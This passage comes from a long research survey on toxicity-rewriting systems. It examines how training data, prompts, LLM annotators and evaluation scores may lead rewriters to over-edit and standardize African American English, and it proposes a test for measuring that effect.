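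When the researchers removed that second requirement and the mechanism that helped the model copy words, a separate classifier passed 100% of the rewritten tweets, up from 99.63%, even though many no longer made sense. The similarity score between rewrite and original fell from 0.947 to 0.876. Even the complete system often replaced a swear word with "big" regardless of its place in the sentence, producing lines such as "you 're big pathetic".

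### Learning from human rewrites

A rewriter trained on parallel pairs learns from thousands of toxic sentences, each paired with a person's rewrite, to produce such rewrites itself. It uses no dictionary of toxic words and no second model to steer it. Its changes depend on the edits those people made, including any unrelated to offence.

ParaDetox is the best-known English collection of such pairs. Logacheva and colleagues built it in four steps:

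1. They took 7,000 sentences from each of three sources: Jigsaw's comments, Reddit and Twitter. A classifier trained on about a million Jigsaw sentences had to score a sentence above 0.8 for it to qualify.
2. Three workers on Toloka, Yandex's crowdsourcing platform, received each sentence and either rewrote it or answered that they couldn't. One of the reasons they could give was that the text was not offensive.
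3. Other workers checked whether the rewrite had the same meaning as the original.
4. If it did, workers checked whether it contained any offence or swear words.

The process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost about $812. The 0.8 toxicity cut-off should exclude many borderline sentences, but it may not exclude harmless sentences in African American English (AAE). For example, Perspective, a different classifier, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" well above 0.8.

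Melnyk and colleagues had assembled the Twitter and Reddit sentences for their own rewriter, using another classifier instead of people to label them. Davidson, Warmsley, Macy and Weber had published that classifier in 2017 with their Hatebase tweets. Classifiers later trained on the same tweets by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues flagged AAE disproportionately often.

The 2017 classifier was a different model trained on the same labels, so it probably marked too many AAE tweets as offensive in the data Melnyk and colleagues used. Of the two million tweets in their training set, 58,642 (about 3%) counted as offensive. One of their examples is "i 'm back b\*tches!!!", which reads as a cheerful greeting.

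Workers could have caught such sentences at the second step by answering that the text was not offensive, but the payment rules made this answer risky. A worker was paid for a rewrite if it passed both checks, but for "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker agreed. Returning the sentence unchanged could lead to a ban.

A worker who receives the harmless sentence "she at work all day today" and calls it inoffensive is paid only if someone else does the same. Changing it to "she is at work all day today" should pass both checks, because the new sentence has the same meaning and no swear words. The rules therefore reward a needless edit to the dialect. This is an inference from the rules, and how often workers responded to the incentive is unknown.

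Another quality rule may discourage dialect spelling. To catch gibberish, Logacheva and colleagues ran each answer through a tokenizer, which prepares text for a language model by keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. If the tokenizer split an answer into about twice as many pieces as it had words, they discarded the answer and banned the worker.

Spellings that follow AAE pronunciation are often rare in edited text, so a tokenizer may break them up too. A six-word answer would have to split into about twelve pieces to trigger the rule, so one or two such spellings wouldn't be enough, but a short answer written mostly in them might trigger it. The possibility of a ban also gives workers a reason to use dictionary spelling. This is again an inference, because the researchers did not test the rule on dialect.

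Workers changed more than the offensive content. Even without special instructions about how to edit, they made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average. Common swear words accounted for about 28% of the changes in the Reddit sentences, 22% in those from Twitter and 3% in those from Jigsaw. Some of the remaining changes were needed too, because the researchers used a short list of swear words and counted other insults with ordinary words. But the researchers also found it "surprisingly common" for workers to normalize a sentence. Workers fixed capitals, punctuation and typing errors, changed "dont" to "don't", and tended to replace colloquial phrases with "more formal and standard language". Some also swapped neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" for euphemisms.

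That finding is about the people who wrote the training pairs, and it doesn't separate AAE from casual English in general. Still, workers were asked only to remove the offence and keep the meaning, not to preserve dialect, so they could change "she at work" to "she is at work" and still follow the instructions.

A model trained on the pairs makes the same kinds of edits. When Logacheva and colleagues trained BART on ParaDetox and gave it "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit", it replaced the swear word with "bad" and also inserted "are" before "still". The original is written like a headline and isn't evidence of AAE, but the same edit in an AAE sentence would undo the copula omission. BART also rewrote "f\*ck you, i wont do what you tell me" as "I won't do what you tell me", adding the capital and the apostrophe.

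*DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) shows that a rewriter can tidy a sentence without detoxifying it. The paper tested rewriters on sentences with disguised swear words, including "I dont have time for this cra&p". The ParaDetox model changed "dont" to "don't" but left the disguised swear word in place, so it had evidently learned to add the apostrophe as a separate edit. It didn't tidy every sentence, and mostly left the wording alone in the other published examples from this test.

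The pairs can also influence a rewriter through a classifier. *Text Detoxification*, the 2025 work on reinforcement learning, trains a language model on a small part of ParaDetox and then lets it generate several rewrites of each toxic sentence. Training makes the model more likely to produce the rewrites with an above-average reward, where the reward is

*R*(*s*, *o*) = λ · NonToxic(*o*) + Sim(*s*, *o*).

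Sim measures how close the rewrite *o* is in meaning to the original *s*, NonToxic is a classifier's estimate that *o* is harmless, and λ is the weight on NonToxic relative to Sim. Changing "he be" to "he is" raises the reward if λ times the gain in NonToxic exceeds the loss in Sim.

The researchers trained that classifier on "the training set", which seems to mean the toxic sentences of ParaDetox and the workers' rewrites. If so, the harmless examples are on average tidier and more formal than the toxic ones. Without anyone intending it, the classifier could learn to treat an apostrophe or an inserted "is" as a sign of harmlessness, and the rewriter would then be rewarded for adding them. Training a second classifier on harmless posts in their original style and comparing the resulting rewrites would show whether this happens.

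### Prompting a large language model

A large language model (LLM) needs only an instruction to act as a rewriter, with no further training. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite toxic sentences, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with some pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences (few-shot). Their best few-shot prompt beat the leading trained systems on ParaDetox. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, but LLMs are still prompted to rewrite text in the same way.

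When a language model is prompted to rewrite text, bias can come from several sources that are harder to inspect than CondBERT's word weights. The model learned what polite writing looks like from its training text and from later training to behave acceptably. Few-shot examples introduce the editing habits of whoever wrote them. The instruction can also call for more than removing offence.

The ParaDetox workers had to write a version that "does not sound offensive" and keeps the same meaning. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) adapted a prompt from *DetoxLLM*. Their prompt is broader, requiring a response that is "completely non-toxic and neutral" and matches "the target style". "I'm so mad at this referee" insults nobody, but it isn't neutral, so a model that follows the prompt literally would tone down the anger.

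*LLM in the Loop* asks for more in the longer prompt it uses only for sentences the model has refused. The model must make the text "respectful, inclusive, and constructive", as well as "clear" and "empathetic", while preserving the speaker's "core intent". A model trained mostly on other varieties of English may not read a blunt complaint in AAE as constructive, even if it contains no insults. The model could also preserve the "core intent" but lose part of the meaning, for example by treating "he be late" and "he is late" as the same complaint. A prompt of this kind asks for a different register as well as a less offensive message, so a model that makes the message more formal is roughly following its instructions.

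Prompts can also ask the model to keep the style similar, as El Attar and colleagues' prompt does. But this instruction doesn't specify which features are style and which are offence, so a model that associates AAE with rudeness could still remove AAE features.

LLMs often change far more of a sentence than they need to. *Text Detoxification* reports that they frequently restructure the entire input, and that ChatGPT tends to rewrite whole sentences. In one sample from *DetoxLLM*, the input is a rude demand to "delete the page" and shut up. The ParaDetox model returned "delete the page and keep quiet", while the LLaMA rewriter that Khondaker and colleagues had trained returned "Please remove the page and kindly remain silent." Both outputs are free of swearing, but "please", "remove", "kindly" and "remain silent" make the second one more formal.

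LLaMA learned this more formal style from training pairs that ChatGPT had written, so the tendency to rewrite everything can pass from one model to another. The researchers chose these few samples to illustrate disguised swearing, so they can't show how often an LLM makes text more formal. They do show that it happens, and counting the remaining swear words would miss this problem.

### Language models in place of annotators

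Human rewrites are slow and unpleasant to collect, so researchers have started using LLMs to write the training pairs. *LLM in the Loop* repeats the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o mini in every role. The model rewrites the sentence, then judges whether its own rewrite has kept the meaning and whether it is still toxic.

The researchers trained one copy of BART on the human pairs and another on GPT-4o mini's. The copy trained on the LLM's pairs scored slightly higher for non-toxicity (0.98 against 0.96) and much higher for fluency (0.91 against 0.71), but lower for preserving content (0.70 against 0.85). *LLM in the Loop* describes the two as comparable. The lower preservation score is the most relevant to over-editing. It is consistent with an LLM that replaces more of each sentence than a human editor would, though the scores don't show whether the lost content was insults or dialect features.

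The researchers then used the same procedure to build ParaDeHate, a collection of 8,276 pairs for hate speech. They started with 11,905 posts that other projects had labelled hateful. About 38% of these were tweets from the Hatebase and Founta collections, and classifiers trained on either collection had flagged Black-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned ones. Half of the posts came from CreHate, from which the researchers took only posts that annotators in all five of its regions had called hate speech.

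Some of the inputs don't look hateful. One published example begins "I hate people who agree with everything I say" and then jokingly asks for a fight. GPT-4o mini changed this to "I find it frustrating when people always agree with me" and added a wish that they would challenge the writer's thoughts. A human annotator in the ParaDetox procedure could have set the tweet aside as not offensive, but here the pair went into the training data, where it trains a rewriter to correct casual exaggeration.

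Another example has several features that AAE allows. The writer tells someone "you a b\*tch", without "are", for getting into "a man u dont know business", without the possessive ending, and closes with "Handle yo own sh\*t". The rewrite includes "It seems inappropriate to involve yourself in matters that do not concern you" and ends "Focus on your own issues." The insult had to be removed, but "you wrong for gettin in a man u dont know business" would have done that and kept the grammar, and "Handle yo own business" would have worked as the ending. The writer's actual dialect is unknown, and one pair can't show how often such rewrites occur, but a training set now in use does include a pair whose rewrite removes the dialect features along with the insult.

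The longer prompt can't have caused most of this formality. GPT-4o mini failed to rewrite 4,103 posts on the first attempt, and the longer prompt produced rewrites for only 474 of them, so at least 94% of the final pairs came from the ordinary prompt.

The count also casts doubt on the quality checks. Subtracting 4,103 from 11,905 and adding back 474 gives 8,276, the size of the finished collection. If those figures are complete, the checks for meaning and toxicity rejected no pairs. In ParaDetox, people other than the rewriters did the checking and rejected most of the rewrites. GPT-4o mini's judgements agreed moderately with a standard similarity score and substantially with a toxicity classifier, so they were not arbitrary. But if the model doesn't count added formality as a loss when rewriting, it is unlikely to reject a pair for that reason.

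ParaDeHate lacks about 30% of the original posts because GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite them. The LLMs that Im and colleagues tested refused texts about nationality and religion disproportionately often. If GPT-4o mini did the same, ParaDeHate has too few examples of removing hostility while still naming the group, which a rewriter must be able to do to handle identity terms well.

SynthDetoxM uses rewrites from nine open-source LLMs and has 4,000 pairs in each of four languages: German, French, Spanish and Russian. It contains no English, so it can't be used to study what happens to AAE. Moskovskiy and colleagues began with texts that people had marked as toxic and used Perspective to remove sentences without a toxic passage. The LLMs then rewrote the remaining sentences, guided by ten examples from human editors. For each sentence, the researchers kept the rewrite with the highest product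 of two scores, one for non-toxicity and one for similarity to the original. If the classifier scored a regional dialect as more toxic, the researchers could therefore end up keeping a rewrite in the standard language, even if one of the nine models had preserved the dialect.

The procedure does remove swearing. In the Russian part, the number of words from a list of toxic vocabulary fell from 4,467 to 14. But one published Russian pair shows the same tidying as in English. The writer calls himself a *muzhik*, roughly "bloke", and calls the people he is addressing sh\*t. The rewrite removes the insult by telling them instead that they are wrong. It also adds a capital letter and a comma, and changes *muzhik* to *muzhchina*, the standard word for "man".

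## How scoring can reward over-editing

Researchers compare rewriters mostly by automatic scores, because paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. The scores also influence what rewriters produce. According to Dementieva and colleagues, one of the top two teams in the TextDetox 2025 competition generated several rewrites of each sentence and used similarity and toxicity scores to choose among them. If a score favours Standard American English (SAE), the rewriters that developers select or train with it will favour SAE too.

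### Three measures and a joint score

Most evaluations measure three things, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists as standard:

- Non-toxicity is a toxicity classifier's verdict on the rewrite.
- Similarity is how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original.
- Fluency is how natural or grammatical the rewrite is.

Each measure usually runs from 0 to 1. The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and then averages the products over all *n* sentences:

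*J* = (1/*n*) Σ *T*ᵢ · *S*ᵢ · *F*ᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ are the non-toxicity, similarity and fluency of the *i*-th rewrite.

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) proposed multiplying the three measures for each sentence before averaging, because averaging first was easy to game. Some earlier papers had averaged each measure over the whole test set and then combined the three averages. To show the problem, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer built a fake system that copied some inputs unchanged and answered the rest with random sentences in the target style. The copies raised the average similarity score, and the random sentences raised the average style score. On a test of making informal English formal, the fake system scored 58.9 by the old method, slightly above two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5. Multiplying sentence by sentence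 cut its score to 7.3, while the real systems got 20.0 and 18.6.

The joint score therefore solves a real problem, but it can't correct errors in the measures it combines. If two of them undervalue African American English (AAE), multiplying them compounds the bias.

### How each measure treats dialect

Toxicity classifiers often score African American English (AAE) as more toxic, so a rewrite that removes an insult but keeps the AAE grammar may get a lower non-toxicity score than one that also standardizes the grammar.

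TextDetox 2025 compares each output with a human rewrite, called the reference. An output gets full marks for non-toxicity if the classifier rates it less toxic than the reference, and zero if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input. If the reference keeps the dialect, an output that keeps it can get full marks too. But if the person who wrote the reference also corrected the grammar, as ParaDetox workers often did with casual English, the output has to be rated less toxic than a standardized sentence to get full marks.

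**Fluency.** One common measure is perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *m* words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*m*) Σ log *P*(*w*ⱼ | *w*₁ … *w*ⱼ₋₁)],

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Researchers who use perplexity this way treat a low value as a sign of fluency. But a model that has read little AAE will find a perfectly fluent AAE sentence hard to predict.

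*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, found higher perplexity on tweets in Black-aligned language than on tweets in white-aligned language. Larger models predicted both kinds better, but the gap didn't close. The two sets contained different tweets, so topic may explain part of the difference. Deas and colleagues used texts with matching content and still found that models generally had higher perplexity on AAE, especially when predicting missing verb phrases.

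The gap persists in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) took 17,479 tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus, used Google's Gemini to translate them into SAE, and tested six open-weight models. The SAE continuation of a tweet was easier for all six to predict, even when the preceding words were in AAE. On the test set, perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for AAE as for SAE. Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 67.7 on AAE and 15.5 on SAE. Some of this gap may come from the translations, since text written by one language model is probably easy for another to predict. None of these studies evaluated rewriters, but perplexity-based fluency measures use the same quantity.

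Krishna and colleagues stopped using perplexity because it has no upper limit and can give good scores to unnatural sentences made of common words. They replaced it with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. Detoxification researchers often use such classifiers too. If the labels follow standard grammar, the classifier will reject "she at work". Krishna and colleagues' version of the combined score multiplies a fluency score of 1 or 0 by the sentence's other scores, so a rejected rewrite gets 0 however well it removed the offence.

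Researchers still use perplexity to measure fluency. *CausalDetox* (2026), a paper on making a language model generate less toxic text, treats lower perplexity as higher fluency and adds an LLM's rating as a second check.

Evaluators usually measure similarity by turning the original and the rewrite into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculating the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that the sentences are close in meaning. TextDetox uses LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings even if they are in different languages. It may do the same for different dialects, in which case replacing AAE with SAE would lower the similarity score very little.

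An embedding model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a change of dialect as a change of meaning. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) cites an argument by Sun and colleagues that metrics for generated text may penalize some dialects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) describes their test, which compares a sentence with two altered versions, one in another dialect and one with a changed meaning. A metric passes only if it rates the dialect version as more similar to the original.

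The AAE and SAE tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* could be used to run this test on LaBSE. The paper's published similarity score of 0.95 is between the original AAE and AAE that Gemini translated back from the SAE version, so it can't replace this test.

### An invented comparison

In this example, the input is "that moron be late every day". Rewrite A is "that guy be late every day", which removes only the insult. Rewrite B is "That guy is late every day", which also standardizes the grammar. Rewrite A is better because "be late" was not offensive. All the scores in the table are invented.

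| | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Rewrite B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

B wins by a wide margin even though A correctly scores higher on similarity. A would win only if B's similarity fell below 0.59.

A outscores B only if both biased measures are corrected. Raising only A's classifier score to 0.95, the same as B's, would bring its product to 0.72, still below B's. Raising only its fluency score to 0.95 would bring the product to 0.63. Raising both would bring it to 0.86.

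A reference can remove A's advantage in similarity too. TextDetox 2025 gives the original a weight of 0.4 and the reference a weight of 0.6, as *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), by one of the entrants, sets out:

*S* = 0.4 · cos(original, output) + 0.6 · cos(reference, output)

Suppose the reference also says "is late". A might have a similarity of 0.95 to the original and 0.88 to the reference, which gives a score of 0.91. B might have 0.85 and 0.98, which gives 0.93. A reference that kept "be late" would favour A instead, so the result depends on how the reference's writer treated the dialect.

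### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

TextDetox 2025 gave its entrants 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. Dementieva and colleagues published two leaderboards, one based on the automatic joint score and the other on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on human ratings to judge toxicity and similarity. The table shows selected results for English.

| System | Automatic score | LLM as judge |
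|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| MetaDetox, a leading entrant | 0.742 | 0.893 |
| mT0, trained on parallel pairs | 0.727 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.708 | 0.858 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.688 | 0.893 |
| Deleting listed swear words | 0.473 | 0.453 |
| Copying the input | 0.353 | 0.370 |

Switching to an LLM judge moves o3-mini from well behind mT0 to level with MetaDetox, and both score higher than the human references. The judge may be giving credit to good paraphrases that differ from the reference. It may also give higher scores to LLM-style writing, which is often more formal. Neither leaderboard counts unnecessary edits separately, so their scores can't distinguish these explanations.

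The automatic score sometimes favours the lighter edit. In Amharic, copying the toxic input unchanged scored 0.461, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.412. Copying keeps the similarity high, and the product doesn't fall to zero if the classifier gives partial credit for non-toxicity.

The references can also make a milder tone part of the target. The organizers had an LLM compare the 600 French references with their originals. It found the same content in 10.8%, a slight change of tone in 61.6% and reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%. Removing an insult softens a sentence, so many of these changes were probably necessary. But a rewriter that drops only the insult and keeps the writer's anger may be further from such a reference than one that also tones down the anger.

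The organizers told Tatar annotators to keep the writer's choice of alphabet and asked those who checked the Hebrew rewrites to minimize stylistic changes. The joint score does not measure whether entrants did the same.

Every test sentence was toxic, so a rewriter that needlessly changes harmless messages loses no points. The Japanese annotator, for example, discarded sentences that were not toxic. The overview reports results by language and doesn't separate African American English from other English.

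Researchers still use scores of this kind. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) evaluates a rewriter for Tatar with the 2025 joint score. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) also multiplies three measures for each sentence, but it counts the words that the output shares with a human reference instead of using embeddings. Adding "is" therefore raises the score whenever the reference contains it.

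*AMEND* generates three rewrites in different styles, has an LLM score them, and picks one. Wang objects to ranking the rewrites by a weighted sum, because a high non-toxicity score can offset a loss of meaning. *AMEND* therefore first rejects any rewrite that scores below 0.72 for preserving meaning or below 0.70 for fluency. The fluency threshold could exclude rewrites in AAE if the LLM scores dialect as poor grammar. In Wang's tests on ParaDetox, the rewrite with the lightest edits won 157 of 276 selections, so choosing by score can favour light editing. Wang doesn't report results for AAE or for harmless text.

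### Agreement with human judges

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different measures agree with human ratings of rewrites. The data came from the 2024 competition and covered 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages. Twenty systems had produced 16,600 rewrites, and native speakers had rated each one for fluency, similarity and toxicity.

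The joint score used in 2024 agreed least with human ratings in every language. It measured fluency with ChrF, which counts the short sequences of letters that an output shares with the reference. In English, ChrF had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency. The 2025 score replaced it with XCOMET, a translation-evaluation model that scores the output using both the input and the reference. The full 2025 score agreed best with human ratings in five languages, and a simpler version that combined only XCOMET and the toxicity classifier agreed best in the other four, including English.

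In five languages, similarity to the original alone agreed better with the human ratings than the mixture of similarity to the original and to the reference. Protasov and colleagues worry that raters may favour outputs that stay close to the original and mark down good paraphrases. That preference would help a writer who wants to keep their own words.

The benchmark shows which measures agree with the raters, but the raters may share the bias. They judged fluency by grammaticality and readability, so a rater who considers "he be late" ungrammatical would give it a low score, and a measure that also scored it low would appear more accurate. The benchmark contains only toxic inputs and has no separate results for AAE. LLMs are not yet a reliable alternative for scoring fluency either. When Dementieva and colleagues tested several, none reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings.

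Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tested whether people prefer narrow or broad edits. Park gave the language model Qwen2.5 7B two prompts. The span-guided prompt marked the harmful words and told the model to rewrite only those. The unguided prompt asked for a "respectful and appropriate" sentence with the same meaning. Thirty-one people each compared the two rewrites of 60 English inputs, which gave 1,860 judgements.

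The unguided rewrite was the most popular choice for 39 inputs and the span-guided rewrite for 15, with no clear winner for six. Among the inputs Park classed as strongly offensive, the span-guided rewrite won 14 and the unguided rewrite won 13. Among the milder inputs, the unguided rewrite won 26 and the span-guided rewrite won only one.

This is evidence that a smaller edit is not always better. The most common reason people gave for choosing the unguided rewrite was that the other one left in too much harm. Narrow edits also went wrong in other ways. For example, the model changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment", which keeps most of the words but reverses the criticism.

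When people chose the span-guided rewrite, their most common reason, in 42% of cases, was that the unguided rewrite had changed too much. For one input that called someone a liar and a fraud, the unguided rewrite suggested a misunderstanding and offered to clear it up. People preferred the span-guided version by 23 votes to 8. The judges hadn't written the messages themselves, so they had less reason than the writers to mind the loss of the writers' style.

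Park's automatic results show how much depends on the formula. For 30 of the inputs, Park combined the reduction in toxicity, Δ*T*, with similarity, *S*:

*Q* = λ · Δ*T* + (1 − λ) · *S*

The span-guided rewrite won 86.7% of the comparisons when only similarity counted (λ = 0), but 23.3% when only the reduction in toxicity counted (λ = 1). A developer can therefore make either strategy look better by choosing the weight. GPT-4o judged all 60 pairs and preferred the span-guided rewrite for five, compared with 15 for the human judges.

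Park took some inputs from HateXplain but left out any that most of its annotators had labelled normal. The study therefore can't show how either prompt treats harmless text. Park doesn't report results by dialect and warns against reading the study as a full assessment of harm across dialects.

### What a direct test would need

The following test is this reference's proposal, not a published protocol. It has one part for harmless text and another for text with a real insult.

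The first part needs pairs of harmless messages with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in SAE. People fluent in AAE should confirm that both versions are natural and inoffensive. The tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* are a possible starting point, but they include profanity and slurs, and three native speakers of AAE checked only 2,000 of them. The rewriter receives every message separately, and the researcher calculates the over-edit rate for each dialect:

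over-edit rate = harmless messages changed / harmless messages submitted

Refusals need a separate count, as do changes to capitals and punctuation, which could otherwise hide changes to words and grammar. The SAE rate provides the baseline, because a rewriter that changes everything edits poorly but isn't necessarily biased.

For example, suppose a rewriter changes 200 of 500 AAE messages and 110 of their SAE counterparts, for over-edit rates of 40% and 22%. It changes both versions in 80 pairs and neither in 270. Of the remaining 150 pairs, it changes only the AAE version in 120 and only the SAE version in 30. If dialect made no difference, those 150 pairs should split about evenly.

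For the second part, the researcher adds the same insult to both versions of each message. Annotators mark the AAE features outside the insult, such as habitual "be", and check which ones remain in the rewrite:

feature retention = AAE features kept / AAE features outside the insult

The input "that moron be late every day and don't nobody say nothing" has two dialect features, habitual "be" and negative concord. The rewrite "that guy be late every day and nobody says anything" keeps only habitual "be", so its retention is 50%. Researchers also need to report how often the insult is removed, because a rewriter that returns every message unchanged would retain 100% of the features. The Standard American English versions also provide a baseline for how many harmless words the rewriter replaces in general.

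*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted AAE features in text generated by three models and text by human speakers. The models used less habitual "be" and negative concord than the speakers, but two of them used more "ain't" in one of the comparisons. A simple total could therefore mislead, because a rewriter might delete a habitual "be" and insert an "ain't", leaving the total unchanged. Annotators should check each original feature individually.

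A researcher could use the same messages to test the scores as well as the rewriters. For each insulting AAE message, a fluent speaker would write one version that removes only the insult and another that also standardizes the grammar. The researcher would then count how often the joint score ranks the standardized version higher, and repeat the count with references that keep the dialect.

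## What happens to African American English

The most direct evidence on how rewriters treat African American English (AAE) is a handful of published outputs. A limited search found no study that ran a rewriter on AAE messages and counted the changes. Several studies give indirect evidence by testing language models on AAE in other tasks, such as translating it on request or continuing a tweet.

### Published rewrites

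Hallinan and colleagues published nine inputs with the outputs of three rewriters. The only input with AAE grammar is the racist remark "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton". ParaGeDi standardized the grammar but kept the allusion to slavery. MaRCo kept the AAE grammar and removed the allusion, and CondBERT did not change the wording.

Hallinan and colleagues ran ParaGeDi without the classifier that normally picks among its candidates, so a classifier's preference for Standard American English (SAE) can't explain this result. Either the paraphraser or the language model that steers it made the change, and running ParaGeDi without steering would show which. MaRCo's output is more encouraging because it kept the negative concord even though, for this dataset, the researchers had given MaRCo's toxic and non-toxic models the highest weights they tried.

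The example is weak evidence of bias because the sentence comes from a set of posts from a Reddit forum about microaggressions, each of which most annotators had marked as offensive. The writer was making a racist remark and may have used AAE grammar to mock Black speakers. If so, the grammar was part of the insult, and ParaGeDi's only mistake was to keep the reference to cotton. A harmless message from an AAE speaker would be a better test.

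ParaGeDi's other outputs seem to reword text generally rather than consistently make it more formal. It expanded "wouldn't" to "would not" in one sentence but shortened "It is" to "it's" in another. On all three test sets, its rewrites were less similar to the originals than those of CondBERT or MaRCo. Dialect features could therefore disappear simply because ParaGeDi replaces a lot of wording.

A second published example is the ParaDeHate pair in which GPT-4o mini removed dialect features along with an insult, though the writer may not have been an AAE speaker.

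The nearest published count of edits is for Arabic. *AraDetox* (2026) compares eight detoxification systems across varieties of the language. The system that made the fewest edits, a GPT version named after Modern Standard Arabic, made about 94 word edits for every 100 words in the original. The dialect versions generally made more. These totals include the removal of offensive words, so they don't show how much of the editing was unnecessary.

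### Translating AAE on request

Deas and colleagues measured how well models keep meaning and tone when they convert AAE into White Mainstream English, a category similar to SAE. Because the researchers asked for the conversion, their results don't show whether a rewriter would do it unprompted, only what a writer could lose if it did.

The team collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four AAE speakers wrote the White Mainstream English versions, with instructions to preserve meaning and tone, leave profanity uncensored and avoid unnecessary changes. The team gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 a one-line request to translate, and trained a smaller model, Flan-T5, on 72 of the pairs.

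AAE speakers then rated translations of 100 texts in each direction on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody rated a translation of a text they had worked on. In the human row, the "into AAE" scores are for the original AAE texts, which the raters judged as if they were translations.

| Translator | Meaning, out of AAE | Meaning, into AAE | Tone, out of AAE | Tone, into AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.53 | 4.51 | 4.67 | 4.55 |
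| Flan-T5, trained | 4.45 | 4.79 | 4.61 | 4.83 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| ChatGPT | 3.80 | 3.99 | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.67 | 4.21 | 4.65 |

All four models preserved meaning less well when translating out of AAE than into it. GPT-4's meaning scores were higher than those of the human texts for translation into AAE, but more than half a point lower for translation out of it. The pattern is weaker for tone, and slightly reversed for ChatGPT.

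Flan-T5 came close to the human translators in preserving meaning, apparently partly because it left more of the AAE in place. Raters gave its output 3.61 for how well it matched White Mainstream English, compared with 4.62 to 4.74 for the GPT models. A toxicity rewriter should leave AAE in place anyway.

The GPT models also replaced words that didn't need translating. Deas and colleagues used Rouge-1, which measures how many words two texts share, to compare each output with the human translation. The untranslated AAE text shared more wording with the human translation (77.4) than the output of GPT-4 (68.9) or ChatGPT (61.6) did. Some of the replacements may be good synonyms, and the models were given no instruction to avoid unnecessary changes, which is often true of rewriting prompts too.

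The models lost some of the meaning by misreading AAE. One text begins "been wilding since a juvi", which the human translator understood as being wild since youth. ChatGPT wrote "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention", which implies that the speaker has a criminal record. Flan-T5 left "he faded" unchanged, although it means that he is high. GPT-4 changed "It used to be broken controllers", which means that there used to be broken controllers, to a statement that controllers would break. When another speaker used the n-word to refer to himself, GPT-4 took it to refer to somebody else.

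The same check found that the models seemed to understand "ain't", double negation and habitual "be", so this study does not document mistakes such as changing "he be late" to "he is late". The models are all several generations old, and current ones may misread fewer expressions.

The models also removed swearing, although they were asked only to translate. Deas and colleagues report that GPT-4 removed 84% of the words on a list of offensive terms when translating out of AAE. Their tables give 16% and 21% for translation into AAE. But these percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's average counts, which show a larger relative drop going into AAE (from 0.25 to 0.06 offensive words per text) than going out of it (from 0.33 to 0.21). It is therefore unclear which direction lost more swearing.

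Removing offensive words doesn't explain the whole loss of meaning. Among texts with no words from the offensive-word list, GPT-4's meaning score was still 0.56 lower going out of AAE than going into it.

### Continuing AAE tweets

A model can also favour SAE when nobody asks it to translate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests this with its 17,479 pairs of AAE tweets and SAE translations. The researchers split both versions of each tweet at matching points, then gave six open-weight models a beginning and measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the AAE or the SAE ending.

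All six models assigned lower perplexity to the SAE ending, even after an AAE beginning. In a second test, where the models chose between the two endings, only four of the six favoured SAE after an AAE beginning. Phi-3 chose the AAE ending 30% of the time, Phi-4 40%, Mistral 43% and Llama 3.1 45%. DeepSeek-R1 chose it about 50% of the time and Gemma-3 63%.

Even that result depends on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a different cutting rule, Phi-4's choice of the AAE ending rose from 40% to 60%, and all six models chose AAE more than half the time. The researchers attribute the rise to bad joins. An ending from the other version of the tweet can repeat or skip a word at the cut, so a model may reject it for reasons unrelated to dialect. They therefore rely more on a score based on probabilities, in which they expect this effect to cancel out:

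score = [log *P*(SAE ending | SAE beginning) − log *P*(AAE ending | SAE beginning)] − [log *P*(AAE ending | AAE beginning) − log *P*(SAE ending | AAE beginning)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the SAE ending after an SAE beginning, and the second is that of the AAE ending after an AAE beginning. The average score was positive for every model under every cutting rule. A positive score shows that the model adapts less well to AAE than to SAE, but doesn't prove that it would switch an AAE writer into SAE. For example, a model that favours SAE by 10 after SAE and AAE by 2 after AAE scores 10 − 2 = 8, although it favours the matching dialect both times.

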